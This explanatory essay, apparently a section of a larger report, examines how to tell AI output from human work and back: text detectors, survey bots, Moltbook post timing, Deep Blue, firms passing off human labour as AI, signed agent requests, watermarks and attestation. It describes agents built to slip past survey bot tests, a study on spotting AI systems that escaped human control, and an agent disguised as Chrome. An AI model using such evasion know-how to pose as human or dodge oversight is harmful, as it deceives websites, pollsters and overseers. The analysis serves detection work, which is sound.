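According to Nakajima and Mizuno, a leading computer science conference used a commercial detector in 2026 to reject 178 papers without review, 18.4% of the submissions to one track. Even if Pangram's false positive rate were 0.11%, the highest rate consistent with their 5,000 abstracts, it would wrongly flag only about one human paper in a track of that size. A more serious concern is that some of the rejected authors may have done the research and written a draft, then had an AI improve the English. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that GPTZero's false positive rate rises about tenfold if its "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts count as AI use. An institution that wants to catch partial help therefore has to accept more false accusations.

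In the opposite case, where a person edits machine text, the text mostly escapes detection. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a study of 6,500 expert-edited texts, which found that the experts' edits made machine text harder to detect, while editing by a model did not make text pass as human. In the study of academic abstracts, fewer than 4% of AI rewrites remained detectable after a further step meant to make them sound human.

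A person can also take only the ideas from a machine and write every sentence themselves. When Desai and colleagues tested such stories, Pangram classified 96% as human, which is correct for the prose. They also tested whether general-purpose models could identify who had come up with the ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 was right for 98% of the stories, Claude Opus 5.5 for 64% and Gemini 4 Argon for 30%. This resembles the chess players who asked an engine only for its evaluation and found the move themselves, except that a story contains more ideas to judge than a single move.

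The best substitute for a rating would be the writer's own earlier work, which few detectors use. Language models may already have learned some of it. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer in 55% of 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from the text alone. In principle, such a model could detect that an essay doesn't sound like its supposed author. But Opus 5.5 identified the writer of 92% of stories by people it said it knew well, and of fewer than 2% of texts by people it said it did not know at all. Most students are in the unknown group, and for writers the model knows well, this kind of check threatens anonymity.

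### Is it worth looking for technical traces?

Some experts doubt that behaviour can reveal an AI agent posing as a person. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, interviewed 14 specialists about spotting AI systems that have escaped human control. They give activity at an inhuman pace, such as posting within a millisecond or working for days without a break, a low detection value because it is easy to mimic. The interviewees preferred to look at output, such as work that goes far beyond what the task requires or is highly sophisticated for a trivial goal.

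The survey experiments suggest the opposite on both counts. Westwood's system adjusted its output to suit its character, and typing was the most effective of Zhang and colleagues' tests. None of the 211 people failed the typing test, while every agent with simple instructions did. The researchers also asked outside experts to build agents that would escape detection. Six agents, whose designers knew nothing about the survey, failed the typing test every time. The seventh, whose designer knew all the tests and could practise on them, was never caught. Mimicry is therefore possible but not easy without inside knowledge, so researchers have good reason to vary their tests and keep them private. The interviewees were also considering a different and probably more determined opponent.

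Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that the threat to surveys is overstated. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. They say passing one questionnaire is much easier than keeping up an account on a panel that checks devices and tracks behaviour over time. That history is the closest thing in survey research to a chess player's record, though only the panel companies can see it. Rothschild and colleagues also complain that Westwood withheld the code, so nobody can reproduce the result.

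How much protection the tests give depends on what the impostor wants. The undetected agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run for a payment of $1, so it would lose money if used to earn survey payments. Someone trying to influence an opinion poll might still consider it cheap. In a poll of 1,500 people split evenly between two candidates, replacing 75 respondents with agents that all choose one candidate would give that candidate a five-point lead. The agents would cost about $470 to run, though the operator would also need 75 accounts that the panel trusts.

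Without technical traces, a website has to rely on agents identifying themselves, for example by signing their requests, or on people proving that they are human. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a Claude agent left an optional comment in six of 35 survey runs, sometimes stating that it was an AI. But Wang and colleagues point out that identification is voluntary, so an operator who wants to deceive will skip it. Technical traces are most useful against operators who don't take the care or spend the money to hide them, who are probably the majority in paid surveys.

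## Can behaviour reveal a person hidden behind a claimed AI?

Behaviour rarely reveals a person hidden behind a claimed AI, because the usual signs, such as slow replies or irregular hours, can also come from a machine. A machine posing as a person can be easier to detect, since it may play too well or type too fast to be human. In most of the known cases of hidden human work, insiders, reporters or the organisation's own records revealed it.

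### Deep Blue's second game

Audiences of the Mechanical Turk could judge it only by its cabinet and its moves. Garry Kasparov had little more evidence in May 1997, when he lost the second game of his match against IBM's Deep Blue and suspected that a person had helped it. At move 36, the computer could have sent its queen after his pawns, as he expected any machine to do. Instead, it exchanged pawns and then placed a bishop where it shut down his counterplay, which Kasparov thought was how a grandmaster would play. He resigned nine moves later, and his team then worked out that he could probably have drawn. That deepened his suspicion, because he couldn't see how a machine that played so well had missed the draw.

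Kasparov compared the game to Diego Maradona's "hand of God" goal at the 1986 World Cup, which was scored with his hand, and asked for the computer's printouts. IBM denied any human intervention and refused to give him the logs during the match, but later published them on its website. They show the program preferring the queen move until late in its search, when its value for that move fell. It then took extra time and switched to the pawn exchange. Deep Blue's designers, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, explain in their 2002 paper *Deep Blue* that the program keeps searching when the value of its preferred move drops sharply.

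The logs show a mechanical reason for a move that had seemed human, which is strong evidence that nobody chose it by hand. They aren't conclusive, because IBM both ran the machine and kept the records. Rerunning the program wouldn't be conclusive either, since a search spread over many processors can choose a different move the second time. Still, no evidence of intervention has emerged, and when his book *Deep Thinking* came out in 2017, Kasparov said that his respect for the Deep Blue team had grown. His suspicion had depended on an outdated idea of how computers play, which he had formed against weaker programs.

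A human choice did matter in the sixth and last game, which Deep Blue won quickly after giving up a knight in the opening. The sacrifice came from its library of prepared openings, and Miguel Illescas, a grandmaster on IBM's team, later said that the team had entered it that morning. The rules allowed the team to adjust the program between games, so this wasn't covert substitution, although many spectators must have thought that the computer had found the sacrifice itself.

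### Timing on a forum for AI agents

Moltbook, a forum where officially only AI agents could post, opened in January 2026. Most of its agents ran on OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model to its owner's computer and prompts the model at set intervals, in a cycle called the heartbeat. Within days, agents seemed to be discussing their own consciousness and founding a religion, and the posts made headlines around the world.

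People wrote some of the site's posts. MIT Technology Review found that a person posing as a bot had written a post that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy shared (Business Today, 2026). The security company Wiz discovered that the site had exposed its agents' credentials, which let anyone with some technical skill post in an agent's name. Wiz's Gal Nagli said there was no way to verify whether an agent or a person had written a post (Fortune, 2026). People didn't need stolen credentials to post, since *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) notes that a person can solve by hand the puzzle that guards posting.

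In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) of Tsinghua University tried to tell agents from people by the timing of posts, using 226,938 posts by 55,932 agents from the site's first fourteen days. Li expected an agent acting on its heartbeat to post at steady intervals, and one prompted by a person to post at irregular intervals. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation (CoV), the standard deviation of the gaps between an author's posts divided by the average gap. Gaps that average four hours with a standard deviation of one hour give a CoV of 0.25.

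Li treats a CoV below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and one above 1.0 as a sign of human prompting. Only 9,838 authors had the five posts that the method requires. Of these, 15.3% had a CoV below 0.5, 54.8% had one above 1.0, and 29.9% were in between.

"Human prompting" can mean that a person types a post, tells the agent what to post about, or writes the standing instructions that it follows for weeks. Only the first is clearly a person's decision passed off as a machine's, and posts of the first two kinds can have the same timing. Practically every agent on the site follows standing instructions written by a person. Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) quotes a developer of business agents who told MIT Technology Review that "humans are involved at every step of the process".

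### Why a scheduled agent can look irregular

The argument from timing works best if agents post every time they wake, but they often don't. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran 13 agents on Moltbook and woke each one about every 20 minutes. They instructed the agents to comment on three posts in every session, but to write a post of their own only "if inspired".

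Suppose an agent wakes every $h$ hours and posts with probability $p$ each time, independently of what it did before. The number of wake-ups from one post to the next then has an average of $1/p$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-p}/p$. The interval $h$ cancels out:

$$\text{CoV} = \frac{h\sqrt{1-p}/p}{h/p} = \sqrt{1-p}$$

An agent that posts on half its wake-ups has a CoV of 0.71. To get below 0.5, it must post on more than 75% of its wake-ups, and to get below 0.3, which Li calls very regular, on more than 91%. An agent could therefore easily fall outside the regular group even if nobody is prompting it.

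The formula never gives a value above 1, so occasional posting can't by itself explain the 54.8%, but other ordinary causes can. If an agent posts every hour while its owner's laptop is on, and the laptop is on for eight hours a day, each day has seven gaps of one hour and one of 17 hours, which gives a CoV of about 1.76. Daily patterns are common on the site. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) reports that all of the 20 most active agents spread their activity unevenly over the day, and several concentrated it in a window of two to six hours. Their owners may have been typing during those hours, or may just have had the computer on.

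The heartbeat may also have changed. Li puts it at four hours or more. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes one of 30 minutes and reports six changes to the site's instructions to agents over 40 days. An agent that kept to its schedule throughout, with ten gaps of four hours and then ten of half an hour, would have a CoV of 0.78.

### The shutdown test

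Li had no accounts known to be autonomous or known to be run by people, so the study needed another way to check that CoV measures human influence. In an earlier version, based on ten days of data, Li found support in other signals. X accounts with no followers, which probably exist only to register agents, owned 18.3% of the most regular agents and 28.5% of the most irregular. Irregular agents also posted more promotional content. In the later version, based on fourteen days of data, neither content nor ownership was significantly associated with timing. Li takes this as a sign that the signals measure separate things. That may be true, but if the earlier agreement counts as evidence for the method, the later lack of association must count against it.

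The later version relies mainly on evidence from a shutdown. After the security breach, Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours, and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand when it returned on 3 February. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after its return, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that accounts under human influence came back first.

The 36.9% is inconsistent with the 54.8% in the same paper. It seems to be left over from the earlier version, which accepted authors with only three posts and classified 2,877 of 7,807 (36.9%) as irregular. The early returners still stand out against the 54.8%, but by much less.

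The shutdown itself also makes an agent look irregular. Imagine one that posts exactly every four hours and falls silent only while the site is down. If it has $n$ normal gaps and one of 44 hours, then

$$\text{CoV} = \frac{10\sqrt{n}}{n+11}$$

The method drops gaps shorter than a second, but the paper mentions no correction for the shutdown. A perfectly punctual machine that posted both before and after the shutdown would have one long gap in its record. With 20 normal gaps its CoV is 1.44, and the CoV stays above 1 for any such agent with at least five posts in the fourteen-day record, so the method would count the machine as human-prompted. Every agent that came back has this long gap, but agents that posted only before or only after the shutdown do not. Returning agents would therefore tend to look more irregular than average even if CoV had nothing to do with people.

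The dates are doubtful too. According to the paper's methods section, the site went down at 17:35 UTC on 31 January and returned at 13:25 on 3 February, nearly 68 hours later. The introduction gives 1 February as the start, which would fit a 44-hour outage. Either way, the site should have been down throughout 2 February, but Li counts 101 comments by four heavy commenters that day. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) quotes a post from the same day, and Zerhoudi and colleagues describe a spike in activity around 1 and 2 February. Perhaps the site was only partly down.

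Even a clean shutdown would have tested something slightly different, because every agent needed its owner to log in again, so the first to return were those with attentive owners. Attentive owners may well prompt their agents more, but they can also leave them to run alone. Li did the study in under three weeks, with extensive help from AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

### Who started the viral posts?

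Li claims that none of Moltbook's viral themes began with a clearly autonomous agent. Li traced six themes to the first account that posted about each. Three of these accounts were irregular, one was mixed and two had posted too little to classify. Four classified accounts are weak evidence for the claim, because if 15.3% of authors are regular, four chosen at random will include no regular one about 51% of the time.

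One of the three irregular accounts shows signs of being a machine. The study traces the consciousness theme to a post of 28 January about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Lewis, a philosopher at Southern Illinois University, mentions what looks like the same post, by an account called Dominus. That night Dominus published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one. The CoV calculation misses this because it uses only posts. Dominus's owner could still have prompted the original post, but the speed of the comments shows that the account was at least partly automated.

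Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active agents that were still active near the end of their 40 days. They classified 99 as irregular, using a CoV cut-off of 0.7. These agents typically had less than four minutes between actions, and the busiest made 58,995 posts and comments with a median gap of 12 milliseconds. They conclude that the agents work in automated bursts separated by idle periods. They therefore inferred software from a high CoV, whereas Li inferred human prompting. Their sample favours automation because it contains only the busiest accounts and includes comments, so it doesn't show that most irregular authors are machines. It does show that irregular timing is compatible with heavy automation.

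Lewis answers the timing argument by noting that an agent may act off its schedule because someone mentioned it, because it is retrying after an error, or because its owner ran out of credit with the model's provider. Lewis concludes that regular timing can settle whether an account is automated, while irregular timing is only evidence. But regular timing doesn't settle who wrote the posts. Someone can write a week's posts on Sunday and have a scheduler publish one every four hours, which would give a CoV of zero.

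A better test would use Wilson and colleagues' 13 agents, which they know were automated, apart from some manual restarts. Each agent ran about 400 sessions in a week, and anyone with the posting times could easily calculate how many agents the thresholds would wrongly classify as human-prompted. Nobody seems to have published this calculation. Thirteen agents would give only a rough estimate of the false positive rate, but there is currently no estimate for the method. Other researchers have been more cautious. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), based on 61 days of data, states that its analysis cannot distinguish autonomous agents from human-directed or human-operated ones.

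### Speed is better evidence than slowness

Lewis found that an agent called eudaemon_0 had published comments of 704 and 763 characters less than a thousandth of a second apart. The longer one would take about two and a half minutes to type at 60 words a minute, so nobody typed it between the two posts.

A person could have written both comments earlier and published them with a script, but the total volume makes this unlikely. The agent published 6,224 comments in eleven days, an average of one every two and a half minutes around the clock. Even at two minutes each, writing them would take nearly 19 hours a day. That rules out one unaided person, but not a team or a person using a language model. In *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, Cha and Kim (2026) similarly treat an account that averaged a post every 3.4 minutes for 15 days as evidence of automation, but note that they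 can't verify that all the accounts are non-human.

Posting speed is weaker evidence of who chose the content than of how it was posted. 10a Labs recorded about 5,000 posts in one minute during a spam campaign. Software must have published them, but one person could have written the template. Under the definition of covert substitution, the campaign could therefore count as a person's message under a machine's name.

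Bayes' rule shows why slow replies are much weaker evidence than fast ones. Suppose a person can never answer a question in under a second. One faster answer, such as 763 characters in a millisecond, then rules out a person composing it live. Now suppose a reply takes three minutes, which is normal for a person but happens with a machine only once in a hundred replies. The slow reply multiplies the odds of a person by nearly 100. But an operator can easily make the program wait three minutes before every reply. A three-minute reply is then about as likely from a machine as from a person, so it doesn't change the odds.

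Many real cases fall between purely human and purely automated activity. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) studied a marketplace where AI agents can offer people paid jobs. One account posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds. Someone pasting from a prepared list could post that fast, so the study also looks for two other signs, reused templates and callback addresses that let software receive the results automatically. Each of the five most active accounts it profiled showed at least two of the three signs.

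Fast, fluent answers are good evidence that a machine produced them, but slow answers could come from a person or a machine, so they don't reveal a person hidden behind a claimed AI. Without a credential or a log that ties each answer to its source, the checker has to find something that a person can do and a machine can't. Kasparov reasoned this way in 1997, but the approach becomes less useful as machines improve.

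### Companies accused of selling human work as AI

In April 2025, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud. Nate had raised more than $40 million on the promise that its AI could buy things from any online shop without human intervention. According to the indictment, its automation rate was effectively zero, and hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre placed the orders by hand. Prosecutors also allege that Saniger hid this from most of the staff by restricting access to the dashboard that showed the rate. The US Securities and Exchange Commission also sued him. When The Information, a technology news site, reported on the manual work in 2022, Nate rejected doubts about its technology.

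Outsiders could not easily tell that Nate was using human workers. Customers saw only that their orders went through. Shops could have recorded the workers' clicks and typing, browser traces that distinguish people from agents, but shops expect human buyers and had no reason to think Nate had promised to use AI.

An investor could have tested Nate's capacity by placing 500 orders at once. If 100 workers each took three minutes per order, the orders would finish in five batches over 15 minutes, whereas software running them in parallel could finish them all in about the time that one takes. A company might say its software limits how many orders it runs at once, which would produce the same batches. But if completion times also rose at night or on public holidays in the Philippines, a technical limit would be a poor explanation.

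Presto Automation sold a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. The SEC found in January 2025 that the company had misled the public about whose speech recognition it used and how much human help the system needed. All the units installed before September 2022 used another company's speech recognition. Presto then claimed that its own version had eliminated human order-taking, when the vast majority of orders needed human help. Presto accepted the SEC's order without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC imposed no fine, partly because of the company's financial condition. Bloomberg had reported in December 2023 that, according to Presto's filings, workers in places such as the Philippines helped with more than 70% of orders.

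Here the human work would have been harder to detect from outside, because people and software shared each order. A driver heard a synthetic voice and usually got the right food, which looks like good speech recognition. A tester could have compared clear orders with mumbled ones. If the mumbled ones took several seconds longer and came out right when rival software failed on the same recordings, a hidden person would be a reasonable guess. But a better speech model that takes longer over difficult audio would produce the same result, so the guess would need checking against the company's staffing records. To hide the delay, Presto would have had to slow down the easy orders too, which is a real drawback at a drive-through.

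Amazon's Just Walk Out shops let customers leave without paying at a till, using cameras and shelf sensors to work out what they took. The Information reported in 2024 that people had reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022, and that the reviewing team in India had more than 1,000 members. Amazon called this inaccurate, saying the staff mainly labelled data to improve the system and checked only a small minority of visits where the software's result was uncertain. Some customers reportedly waited hours for their receipts, but this can't distinguish the two accounts, because human checks and slow software can both cause delays. Comparing receipt times for simple and complicated visits would not have shown whether people reviewed 5% of sales or 70%.

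Builder.ai, a London company that sold custom apps, is a less clear case of humans standing in for AI than its reputation suggests. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that the company, then called Engineer.ai, relied mostly on human engineers while promoting its AI, an approach the company described as "human-assisted AI". It collapsed in 2025 after a lender seized most of its cash and it admitted that its sales were far lower than it had told investors. A claim then spread online that its AI assistant, Natasha, was really 700 engineers in India. Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter *The Pragmatic Engineer*, interviewed former staff and found this false. Builder.ai had a real code-generating tool as well as a large workforce of developers, and customers knew that developers were building their apps.

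Behaviour could not have shown much in this case. An app that takes weeks to arrive could come from people, software or both, and its timing is almost no help in telling which. Analysts might have found signs of a language model in the code, but the company openly sold a mixture of human and software work. Its investors needed to know how much of the work the software did, and only the company's internal records could have shown that.

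## What can provenance records and agent identity prove that behaviour cannot?

Provenance records and agent identity can prove which key signed a message or which program produced an output far more reliably than any behavioural test, but they rarely prove who made the decision. A provenance record is made when an output is produced and states who or what produced it. Agent identity is a checkable credential that ties an AI agent's actions to a key, an operator or a responsible person. Someone has to set both up before a dispute begins, whereas behavioural tests can use data that already exists, such as a chess player's moves and clock times.

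### How an agent signs a web request

A browser identifies itself to a website with a line of text called a user-agent string, and anyone can put any name in it. Websites also recognise bots by their internet addresses, but cloud companies rent the same addresses to many customers. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes a replacement for these methods, known as Web Bot Auth. Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google. The paper is a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

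The scheme uses a pair of keys. The private key makes signatures, and the public key can check them but cannot make them. An agent's operator keeps the private key and publishes the public one at a fixed address on its own website. Each request then goes through four steps:

1. The agent assembles a short text containing the name of the site it is visiting, the address of its operator's public keys, the time, an expiry time and a fingerprint of the key.
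2. It signs this text with the private key and sends the signature with the request.
3. The site goes to the address and downloads the public keys, unless it has a recent copy.
4. The site picks the key with the matching fingerprint and checks the signature and the expiry time.

If the check succeeds, whoever controls that web address vouches for the key that signed the request. An attacker can still fool a site that looks up stored keys only by fingerprint. The attacker publishes a key at their own address and visits the site once, so that it stores the key. They then sign a second request that gives ChatGPT's address instead. The site finds the attacker's key, accepts the signature and records a visit from ChatGPT. OpenAI could not stop this, because the site never checks OpenAI's keys. Meunier and Major therefore require sites to store each key together with the address it came from.

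Guessing a valid signature is practically impossible, so the main risk is a stolen key or a copied signature. An operator can delete a stolen key from its website, but sites will accept it until their stored copies expire, which takes a day in the draft's example. A copied signature does less damage. A minimal signature covers only the site's name, so an eavesdropper can reuse it for any page of that site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend a limit of 24 hours and encourage agents to sign the page address as well.

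### Signed agents in use

Cloudflare introduced a category of "signed agents" in August 2025. Lee's *The age of agents* describes these as agents that end users direct and that run on platforms that sign their requests. The first group consisted of ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, and the remote browser providers Browserbase and Anchor Browser.

The Cloud browser in OpenAI's ChatGPT Work now signs its requests too. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel, which host other websites or filter their traffic, verify the signatures automatically. At launch the browser could not log in to websites or complete payments, the actions for which a website would most want to know who was responsible.

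Cloudflare has since moved signed agents into its general list of verified bots. Cloudflare's *Verified bots* labels a bot "direct" if only its operator can send requests through it, and "intermediary" if many end users can. A site may trust an intermediary's operator but have no reason to trust the user, and Cloudflare is experimenting with passing on information about that user. Amazon's AgentCore, a service for running agents, wants each of its business customers to sign separately, but Cloudflare notes that this would not identify individual users.

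### The hand behind the key

Meunier and Major state that a valid signature does not establish who operates the agent, whether it is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. It also doesn't show who chose the action, since the browser platform can sign requests without involving the language model. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent let users take over the remote browser, for example to type a password. A signature that covers only the site's name and the operator's address is the same whether the model or a person is clicking. Conversely, when an AI agent works in someone's own logged-in browser, it uses that person's account, so the website receives the right login.

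Moltbook shows how little a valid credential can mean, because its exposed backend let people post under any agent's name.

Signatures would have solved part of this problem. If each agent had signed its posts with a private key kept on its owner's computer, and Moltbook had stored only the public keys, a thief who copied the database could not have signed posts as any agent. An intruder who could alter the database could still have replaced the public keys. An owner could also have written a post and signed it with the agent's key, so a signature would have narrowed the possible authors to the agent and its owner without showing which of them wrote the post. Li's timing method can't reliably tell them apart either.

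A missing signature is even less informative. Meunier and Major say that a site learns nothing about a visitor who doesn't sign, which is almost right. If 2% of visits come from agents and half of those agents sign, then about 1% of unsigned visits come from agents. The missing signature halves the odds that a visitor is an agent, but only by ruling out agents that are willing to identify themselves. Choudhary and colleagues point out that websites fall back on behavioural detection for agents that don't sign.

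### Credentials that name a responsible person

Web Bot Auth deliberately leaves out delegation, which covers whom an agent acts for and what it may do. If Ana asks an agent to buy printer ink for up to $60, a delegation credential would be a signed statement that names Ana and the agent, limits the agent to that task and budget, and gives an expiry time. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose building such credentials from existing login technology, with one token for the user, one for the agent and one that links them.

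The shop checks the signatures and compares the purchase with the permission. If the agent tries to spend $600, the shop can refuse. If Ana later disputes a $55 order, the shop can show what she authorised. This is probably all a shop needs, although the signatures don't show whether the agent picked the ink or only filled in the form after Ana picked it. A chess organiser would get much less from the credential, because the organiser already knows who entered the tournament and wants to know who is choosing the moves.

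In September 2025, Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol, which records a user's instructions and the final shopping basket in signed "mandates". Visa followed in October with its Trusted Agent Protocol, which builds on the same kind of web signatures as Cloudflare's scheme.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. It launched an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). The same month, NIST asked in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) what information an agent's identity should contain, whether it should last beyond a single task, and how organisations should issue and revoke keys. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and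 authorization controls for AI agents*, the premise is that companies should treat agents as identifiable entities instead of letting them run anonymously under shared credentials. If three employees and ten agents use one password, the access log doesn't identify which of them acted.

NIST received more than 600 formal responses and is planning a project to demonstrate the technology, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, an Identiverse conference session description. NIST does not appear to have issued a standard yet.

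### One account per person

Personhood credentials, proposed by Adler, Hitzig and colleagues in 2024, show that an account belongs to a unique human without naming the person. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that an applicant is a real person who has not already received a credential, then issues one. When the holder joins a website, their phone creates a pseudonym for that site and a mathematical proof that the pseudonym is backed by a valid credential, without revealing which one.

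A credential always produces the same pseudonym on a given site, so the site will detect an attempt to open a second account with it. The credential produces a different pseudonym on another site, and the two sites can't link the pseudonyms even if they compare records with the issuer.

With personhood credentials, Chess.com could ban a person rather than just an account, without knowing who the person was. TarjeiJS reports in *100,000 Accounts Closed Per Month As Chess.com Eyes New Anti-Cheating Measures* that nearly 40% of the accounts Chess.com closes are at most two weeks old. Some of these probably belong to people who came back after an earlier ban.

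On Moltbook, the credential would have shown how few people were involved. Li cites Wiz's finding that roughly 17,000 human accounts operated the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. In a survey, someone who wanted 75 fake respondents would have to persuade 75 people to lend their credentials, rather than just open 75 accounts.

None of this shows who is typing. A person can hand a verified account to an AI agent, and Adler and colleagues suggest that people could vouch for their agents this way. The credential limits how many accounts one operator can run, so it is useful against large-scale deception but does almost nothing to stop a single chess player from using an engine.

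The best-known deployment is World ID, from a company that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded. It scans people's irises with a device called the Orb to check that they have not already registered. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered the company to stop collecting this data. EU governments are due to offer citizens digital identity wallets by the end of 2026. These will let people prove a single fact, such as being over 18, and use pseudonyms, but they are not mainly designed to limit people to one account per site.

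### Signed histories and watermarks

Other methods attach the record to the content itself. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and Google, publishes a standard for signed histories called manifests. A manifest lists facts about a file, such as the camera or AI model that made it and the edits since. It also contains a signature from the device or program and a hash, which is a short fingerprint calculated from the file's data. Someone checking the file recalculates the hash and verifies the signature. If anyone has changed a pixel without signing the change, the hashes won't match.

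A provenance manifest is easy to remove, for example by taking a screenshot, so a missing one proves nothing. A valid manifest proves that a particular key signed its statements, but not that they are true. In 2025 a photographer got Nikon's Z6III camera to sign an AI-generated image by exploiting its multiple-exposure mode, and Nikon revoked the certificates. Even a camera without such a flaw will sign a photograph of a synthetic image on a screen.

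Plain text loses its manifest when somebody copies and pastes it, but a watermark can survive because it is in the choice of words. In the method of Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), the program uses a secret key and the previous word to split the vocabulary at random into a green half and a red half before it chooses each word, then favours the green words. Anyone with the key can repeat the splits and count the green words. A writer who doesn't know the key should choose green words about half the time, so 75 green words out of 100 gives a z-score of 5.

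This is the coin model from chess, except that here the coin is fair. The secret key decides which words are green, so the expected score does not depend on the writer's skill or vocabulary, and the test does not need a skill estimate that could be out of date, as an Elo rating can be. A non-native speaker with a limited vocabulary has the same chance of a false positive as a novelist. But the tester has to ignore repeated phrases, because the same pair of words always gives the same result.

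Editing weakens the signal. Each result depends on a word and the one before it, so replacing 20 of the 100 words at random leaves only about 64 of the original results. The expected number of green words falls from 75 to 66, and the z-score falls to 3.2. If the same proportion of a 300-word text were replaced, the score would still be about 5.5. Rewriting every sentence would remove the watermark.

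Google watermarks text from its Gemini models with a related method, SynthID. A watermark can identify only text from a model whose developer added one, and people who run an open-weight model on their own computers can switch the watermark off.

### Records of the run

A company that claims its AI does the work could prove it with logs that tie each output to the computation behind it. Deep Blue's logs were of this kind, but IBM kept them itself. An operator that keeps its own logs can send an independent party a hash of the log after every decision, so that any later change to the log can be detected. The operator could still write a false entry in the first place.

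Hardware attestation makes that harder. Some processors contain a private key from the manufacturer. When a protected program starts, the processor calculates a hash of the software and signs it. A customer can then check that the hash matches the program the company says it is running. Apple uses a version of this in its Private Cloud Compute service so that outsiders can verify which software handles AI requests from iPhones.

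An investor in Nate, the shopping app whose contractors allegedly placed its orders by hand, could have asked for an attested log of each order. The attestation would still have been valid if the attested program sent difficult orders to a call centre and passed back the results. So an auditor would also have to read the program and find out where it gets its answers.

Attestation also depends on the manufacturer's key staying secret. In October 2025 researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that extracted such keys from recent server hardware with less than $1,000 of equipment. The attack requires physical access to the machine, so remote hackers can't use it, but a company that fakes its own AI could. Nobody seems to have used attestation yet to settle an accusation of hidden human work.

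### Chess starts watching the players

Chess.com now uses direct monitoring as well as statistics to detect cheating. The August 2025 *Fair Play Update* announced that everyone in Titled Tuesday must use Proctor, the site's real-time monitoring software, from September. Proctor is closer to an arbiter than to a signature, because it can catch someone consulting an engine. It can miss an earpiece or a helper, so the statistical tests are still necessary.

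Chess.com reported strong attendance in the first few tournaments but gave no figures for Proctor's effect on cheating. Account closures aren't a good measure of it either. The site closed the accounts of 16 titled players in August 2025, the month before the requirement, and an average of about 13 a month in the first quarter of 2026. That difference could easily be due to chance. Even if the software worked, closures could fall because it deterred cheats or rise because it caught more of them. The figures also cover the whole site, and Titled Tuesday is only a small part of it.

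Chess.com could measure Proctor's effect on cheating by counting overperformers, as it did in its 2024 study. In a tournament with 438 players, about five should overperform by chance. If cheating made another 1% of players overperform before Proctor and 0.5% afterwards, the average number of overperformers would fall from about 9.4 to 7.2. That difference would be too small to detect in one tournament, but over 50 tournaments before and 50 after, it would total about 110 players, nearly four standard deviations. Chess.com must have had enough tournaments for this comparison by late 2026, but it would need to allow for changes in who enters, because some honest players may have left to avoid the monitoring.

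### Disclosure under European law

The law can require people to disclose AI use even when no test would detect it. Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of generative systems must mark their output in a machine-readable way. Organisations that publish deepfakes, or AI-generated text on matters of public interest, must say so, with an exception for text that a person has reviewed and takes editorial responsibility for.

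These duties apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed that generative systems already on the market would not need to add the machine-readable marks until 2 December 2026. Under the first draft of a voluntary code of practice, from December 2025, providers would combine signed metadata with invisible watermarks. That seems sensible because each can survive where the other fails.

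Article 50 of the EU AI Act doesn't cover most cases in which a machine secretly stands in for a person, or a person for a machine. A chess engine doesn't interact with the cheat's opponent, and the Act exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes from the duties on deployers. A shopping agent mostly deals with a web server, so the duty to tell people they are interacting with an AI probably doesn't help the shop. The Act also doesn't require companies to disclose that a person is doing the work of a supposed AI. The American cases against Nate's founder and Presto relied on ordinary securities and fraud law.

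### Amazon and the undeclared shopper

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity tested whether a website can use the law to make agents identify themselves. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of concealing the agent by misidentifying Comet as Google Chrome. Amazon had asked Perplexity in August to be open about its agents and put technical restrictions on Comet when Perplexity refused, so it had detected the agent without any declaration.

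Perplexity had a practical reason to refuse the user-agent string, which would have let Amazon identify and block its assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026). Perplexity called the legal threat bullying (quoted in Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool*, 2025) and a threat to user choice. Disguise can also have a technical justification. Meunier and Major note that an agent built on Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, may present itself as Chromium so that pages display properly. With Web Bot Auth, such an agent could keep the Chromium name and add a signature, which weakens this justification for hiding.

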